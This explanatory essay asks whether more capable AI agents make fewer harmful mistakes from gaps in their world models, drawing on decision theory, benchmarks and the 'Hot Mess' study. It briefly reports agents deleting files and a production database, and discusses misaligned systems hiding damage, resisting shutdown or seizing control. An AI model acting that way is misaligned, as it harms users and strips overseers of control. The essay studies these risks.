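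A small trial limits the damage from effects that nobody foresaw. Suppose an agent wants to install an update at 1,000 sites, and the update has a 30% chance of breaking each one. If the agent starts with ten sites, there is a 97% chance that at least one breaks, and on average about three sites break instead of 300. Waiting a week before continuing delays the intended improvement at the other 990 sites by a week.

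But if the update causes trouble only when more than 200 sites try to use the same server at once, a trial on ten sites won't reveal the problem. A small trial is a poor test of a shared system that fails above a certain load, because the trial doesn't reach that load.

Backups work differently, by letting people recover from some mistakes. A backup helps only if the same mistake can't destroy it too. For the developer whose agent reportedly deleted 48,000 files and their stored history, a daily copy on a system the agent couldn't write to would have limited the loss to a day's work. Backups can't undo actions such as sending an email or injuring someone.

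Asking a person to confirm destructive steps takes little time if such steps are rare. If an agent takes 500 actions a day and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one, checking everything takes almost three hours, while checking only ten deletions takes about three minutes. This approach depends on recognising which actions are destructive. A rule requiring confirmation only before commands containing the word "delete" might have let through the Prisma command that reportedly emptied a live website's database. A confirmation request may also describe the action as the agent understands it. For example, a person asked "Clear the test folder?" may approve without knowing that the folder contains links to the originals.

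Reported incidents don't show how often these safeguards work, because few people report a deletion that a permission check blocked.

A planner that prefers reversible actions must also judge what is reversible, and its model may be wrong about that. An agent's model could easily have been wrong about Railway's 48-hour rule, for example. Reversing an action also may not undo its consequences. Anyone can restore power to the pump's circuit in a second, but this won't repair a tank that burst while the power was off. Engineers can check whether a known undo procedure works by trying it on a disposable copy, but for the pump, the test would have to include the tank, and somebody would have to know that the two were connected.

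## Do more capable AI systems make fewer of these mistakes?

A more capable planner might know that the pump and the tank were connected, or might ask somebody before cutting the power. People who think capability reduces these mistakes argue that no system can be good at many different tasks without an accurate world model, and that a good planner can tell when a fact is worth checking. Skeptics reply that the world is always larger than the agent, that more capable agents get longer tasks and more power, and that an agent's own actions create situations no data describe. All five claims could be true together, so it matters how strong each one is.

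### What competence proves about a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a version of the first premise. Their agent receives goals made up of a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine in a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Suppose that for every goal with at most n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out every transition probability P in its environment with an error of at most

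√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a switch works 20% of the time. An experimenter asks the agent to press it 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, at most k successes or more than k. A competent agent chooses the first goal if k is well above 20 and the second if k is well below, so the k at which its choice changes reveals the probability. The agent must therefore contain this information, even if its designers never gave it an explicit model.

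The error shrinks as the agent handles longer goals. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of agents that pursue only immediate results need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions and shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

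The theorem supports the premise best for common events. The table shows what it implies for an agent with δ = 0.1.

| True probability of an event | Largest error if the agent handles 101 sub-goals | Sub-goals needed to get the error below a tenth of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 percentage points | About 220 |
| 1% | 1.5 percentage points | About 22,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.47 percentage points | About 222,000 |

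In the last row, the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent this competent doesn't need to learn every low-probability transition.

The theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. It therefore doesn't cover a chemical plant that can explode, because nobody can return the plant to its earlier state. Many of the worst results of an omission are irreversible.

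The theorem lets us infer an agent's knowledge only from goals we already know it can achieve. To conclude that an agent knows what happens when the pump loses power, we would first have to know that it succeeds at goals that involve cutting the power. An agent could do well on every task its developers tried without ever needing that fact. Even perfect competence at every goal in one environment doesn't require knowing which of two linked variables causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent needs such causal knowledge to adapt when the environment changes.

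In experiments with agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered world model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The lower average suggests that the model as a whole became more accurate, but it doesn't show that the model is right about the particular transition a plan depends on.

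Vafa et al. (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found something similar in models trained on games, logic puzzles and navigation. The models did well on existing tests of their world models, but stricter tests showed that these world models were much less coherent than they had seemed. Such a model could fail when used for a slightly different task.

### When checking looks worthless

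The second premise relies on a standard calculation in decision theory, the value of information:

value of checking = expected result if the planner learns the answer first − expected result of its best plan without checking

Suppose cutting power to the circuit saves $10,000 if the circuit runs only lights, but causes a $500,000 loss if it runs the cooling pump. Leaving the power on saves nothing. An engineer can find out which it runs for $200 by reading the wiring diagram.

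| Probability that the circuit runs the pump | Best result without checking | Result after checking, before the fee | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 (leave the power on) | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| 1% | $4,900 (cut it) | $9,900 | $5,000 |
| 0.1% | $9,490 (cut it) | $9,990 | $500 |
| 0.01% | $9,949 (cut it) | $9,999 | $50 |
| 0 | $10,000 (cut it) | $10,000 | $0 |

The check is worth $200 whenever the probability is above 0.04%. A planner that has never considered the pump is in the last row. It computes the value of checking as zero, so it would turn down the diagram at any price. Calculating faster or more accurately doesn't help, because zero is the correct answer to the calculation it is doing.

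The planner can avoid the result in the last row without considering the pump. If it has only the information that one in twenty changes to the power supply disables some unlisted protection, and assumes the same $500,000 loss, checking is worth $9,500. "What else does this circuit power?" is then worth asking even if the planner has no information about cooling pumps. A more capable planner might be better at learning which kinds of action tend to have unlisted effects. This seems the best reason to expect improvement, although asking helps only if a person or some other source can provide the answer.

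### Can an agent catch up with the world?

In 2024 the computer scientists Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. They expect this to remain true however much computing power grows. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises their argument that although more computing power allows larger models, the world becomes more complex at the same time. One reason is that people can use the extra power to sense the world in more detail, which leaves more to model.

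*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically an agent that is part of its environment and therefore always smaller than it. One example of such an environment is Conway's Game of Life, a grid where each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour one step ahead requires knowing the colours of nine cells, two steps ahead requires 25, and 100 steps ahead requires 40,401. The grid is infinite, so an agent made of cells can't store all of it, however large the agent is. The paper concludes that an agent in such a world should never stop learning.

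More resources may still help if they grow fast enough. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) compares how quickly a decision-maker's memory grows with how quickly the world's complexity grows. If memory grows faster, the best achievable performance eventually improves. Otherwise, under certain assumptions, the best achievable performance eventually gets worse, even though the decision-maker has more memory.

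*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also presents a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). According to this hypothesis, the internal representations of AI models converge on a shared picture of reality as the models grow. If so, an agent trained in a good enough simulator could perform well in the real world without further learning.

The big world hypothesis implies that an agent's world model will always have gaps, but a gap does harm only if it matters to the plan. An agent that books meeting rooms can ignore nearly everything about the world. If its task stays the same while its model improves, it may eventually have no relevant gaps left. The argument that more capable agents won't make fewer of these mistakes therefore depends heavily on what people ask them to do.

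### Longer tasks and wider powers

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) observes that people entrust AI with more general and more consequential tasks as it becomes more capable. Suppose an agent makes a harmful false assumption on 1% of steps. If its tasks have 20 steps, it makes at least one such assumption in about 18% of them. A better agent might make one on only 0.1% of steps, but if its tasks have 1,000 steps, it makes at least one in about 63% of them. An agent that notices and corrects its errors along the way would do better.

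Longer plans also require more accurate models. The safe-horizon formula in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that planning ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times more accurate.

A harmless omission from an agent's world model can become harmful when the agent controls more of the world. Suppose an agent runs a farm that takes 0.1% of a river's flow, and its model assumes that irrigation has no effect on the river. The farm's records fit this model almost perfectly. The agent does so well that 900 farms along the river adopt it, and together they take 90% of the flow. The model is the same, but the agent's success has created a situation that no farm has records of. If the farms adopt the agent one at a time and somebody measures the river, the agent can learn about the effect before the river is gone. If they all adopt it in the same spring, it may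 not have time.

People decide how long an agent's tasks are and what it can access, so longer tasks and broader access aren't inevitable. A company could give a better model the same tasks and access as the old one and use the whole improvement to increase safety.

### Whether newer models notice what they don't know

In tests, more capable language models have shown little automatic improvement. In *AbstentionBench*, the test in which many questions had no definite answer, larger models were no better at declining to answer than smaller ones. *AbstentionBench* also found that post-training, the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant, made models better at declining in general, but not when the question left out necessary information, which is the case closest to an incomplete world model. The post-training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers made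 models worse at declining.

The link between ability and caution also depended on the type of question. Models that were more accurate on maths problems tended to be better at declining maths problems with missing information, but more accurate models were worse at declining questions about events after their training data ended.

The problem persists in more recent models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models usually answered solvable questions correctly but declined only 18.6–41.4% of questions that lacked essential information. After further training by trial and error, the models detected more of the gaps and declined more of the questions. They still declined a smaller share than they detected, because they sometimes recognised that information was missing and gave a definite answer anyway, an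 error that a better world model would not correct.

Different training rewards may help. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models decline underspecified tasks more reliably when training rewards efficient reasoning. Together, these studies suggest that caution depends more on what developers reward than on general ability. Developers can change those rewards, but better scores alone won't necessarily make models more cautious.

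### Are the failures systematic?

Hägele and colleagues asked whether AI models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. For example, suppose an agent has to delete a test volume but sometimes deletes the production volume instead. If each wrong deletion counts as an error of 1, the figures are as follows.

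| Attempts in which it deletes the wrong volume | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Half | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| One in ten | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The most dangerous agent in the table is also the most coherent, so error-incoherence can rise even as the number of mistakes falls.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more of its error came from variance. This was true even within the same task, where longer and shorter attempts had similar success rates. In one model family, the larger models' errors were more consistent than the smaller models' on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures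 to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

A gap in an agent's world model can cause either bias or variance. An agent that always assumes a volume is used only for testing will delete it every time, which is bias, while one that doesn't know and guesses will delete it on some attempts, which is variance. The results therefore don't show how many failures came from missing knowledge, and the tasks weren't designed to hide facts from the models. The results do suggest that a fixed false belief was not the main cause of errors on the longest tasks.

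The distinction also affects which remedies work. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias, the error the answers shared, stayed the same. They add that averaging is impractical for actions in the real world, since an agent usually can't reset the situation and try again.

Several critics think the study claims too much. A central objection in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that the study groups bias due to lack of ability with bias due to an unwanted inclination. It counts both a wrong belief and a wrong goal as bias, although they call for different remedies. In the replies, members of the research team agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligent systems, and that "coherence" was a confusing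 name for what they had measured, but they stood by the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors. Another post, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the inconsistent errors have at least three causes.

### Fewer mistakes can do more damage

These studies measure how often models make mistakes, or what kind they make, on a fixed set of tasks. The harm agents do also depends on how much they act and how much damage each mistake causes. The table compares two invented agents.

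| | Earlier agent | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per week | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that rest on a harmful false assumption | 1% | 0.2% |
| Mistakes per week | 10 | 40 |
| Average loss per mistake | 1 hour of work | 10 hours of work |
| Total loss per week | 10 hours | 400 hours |

The later agent is five times as reliable but does 40 times as much damage. It may still be worth having, since it also does 20 times as much work. A test like *AbstentionBench* provides evidence about only the second row, and even that evidence comes from exam-style questions.

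The average loss depends on backups, permissions and how quickly somebody notices the mistake. A more capable agent could reduce the loss, because it may recognise its own mistake and repair the damage. It could also increase the loss if people remove safeguards because of its good record.

### Could ignorance alone cause a catastrophe?

Some researchers concerned about extreme risks from AI worry mainly about wrong goals. They think a system powerful enough to kill most of humanity would understand the world well enough to foresee that result, and would choose another plan if its goals were sound. Others expect accidents. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a member of the *Hot Mess* team, thinks risks similar to industrial accidents or misinformation are more likely than a single misaligned system taking control. Sohl-Dickstein is referring to erratic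 behaviour, but a reliable agent with a gap in its world model could also cause an accident.

Richens and colleagues' theorem gives some support to the claim that a sufficiently powerful system would know enough to avoid these mistakes. Overcoming human resistance would presumably take a long series of successful steps, and an agent that can complete many such series must have learned a good deal about its environment. But causing a disaster by accident takes less knowledge than causing it on purpose. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb raised its yield by accident just by putting lithium-7 in it, though they would have needed to understand what lithium-7 would do to raise the yield deliberately. An agent also doesn't have to seize power if people have already put it in charge of an electricity grid. And the theorem doesn't cover disasters that have never happened and can't be undone.

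Sound goals still provide some protection after the plan has begun. An agent that wants what people want has no reason to hide the damage or resist being switched off, as a system with wrong goals might, and it will help repair what it can. Ignorance would therefore cause a catastrophe only if the harm were very fast, irreversible, or hard to notice until it was too late. This makes such a catastrophe less likely than the list of possible omissions might suggest, but still possible.

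The disagreement is largely about whether AI systems will have the power to cause a global disaster before they know enough to foresee it. People have been in that position before. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as a safe replacement for toxic refrigerants, and nobody considered what they might do in the upper atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to cut production. The damage built up slowly enough for scientists to discover it and for governments to act. If AI systems could invent a chemical and put it into worldwide use within months, people would have much less time to find out what the systems' world models had left out.
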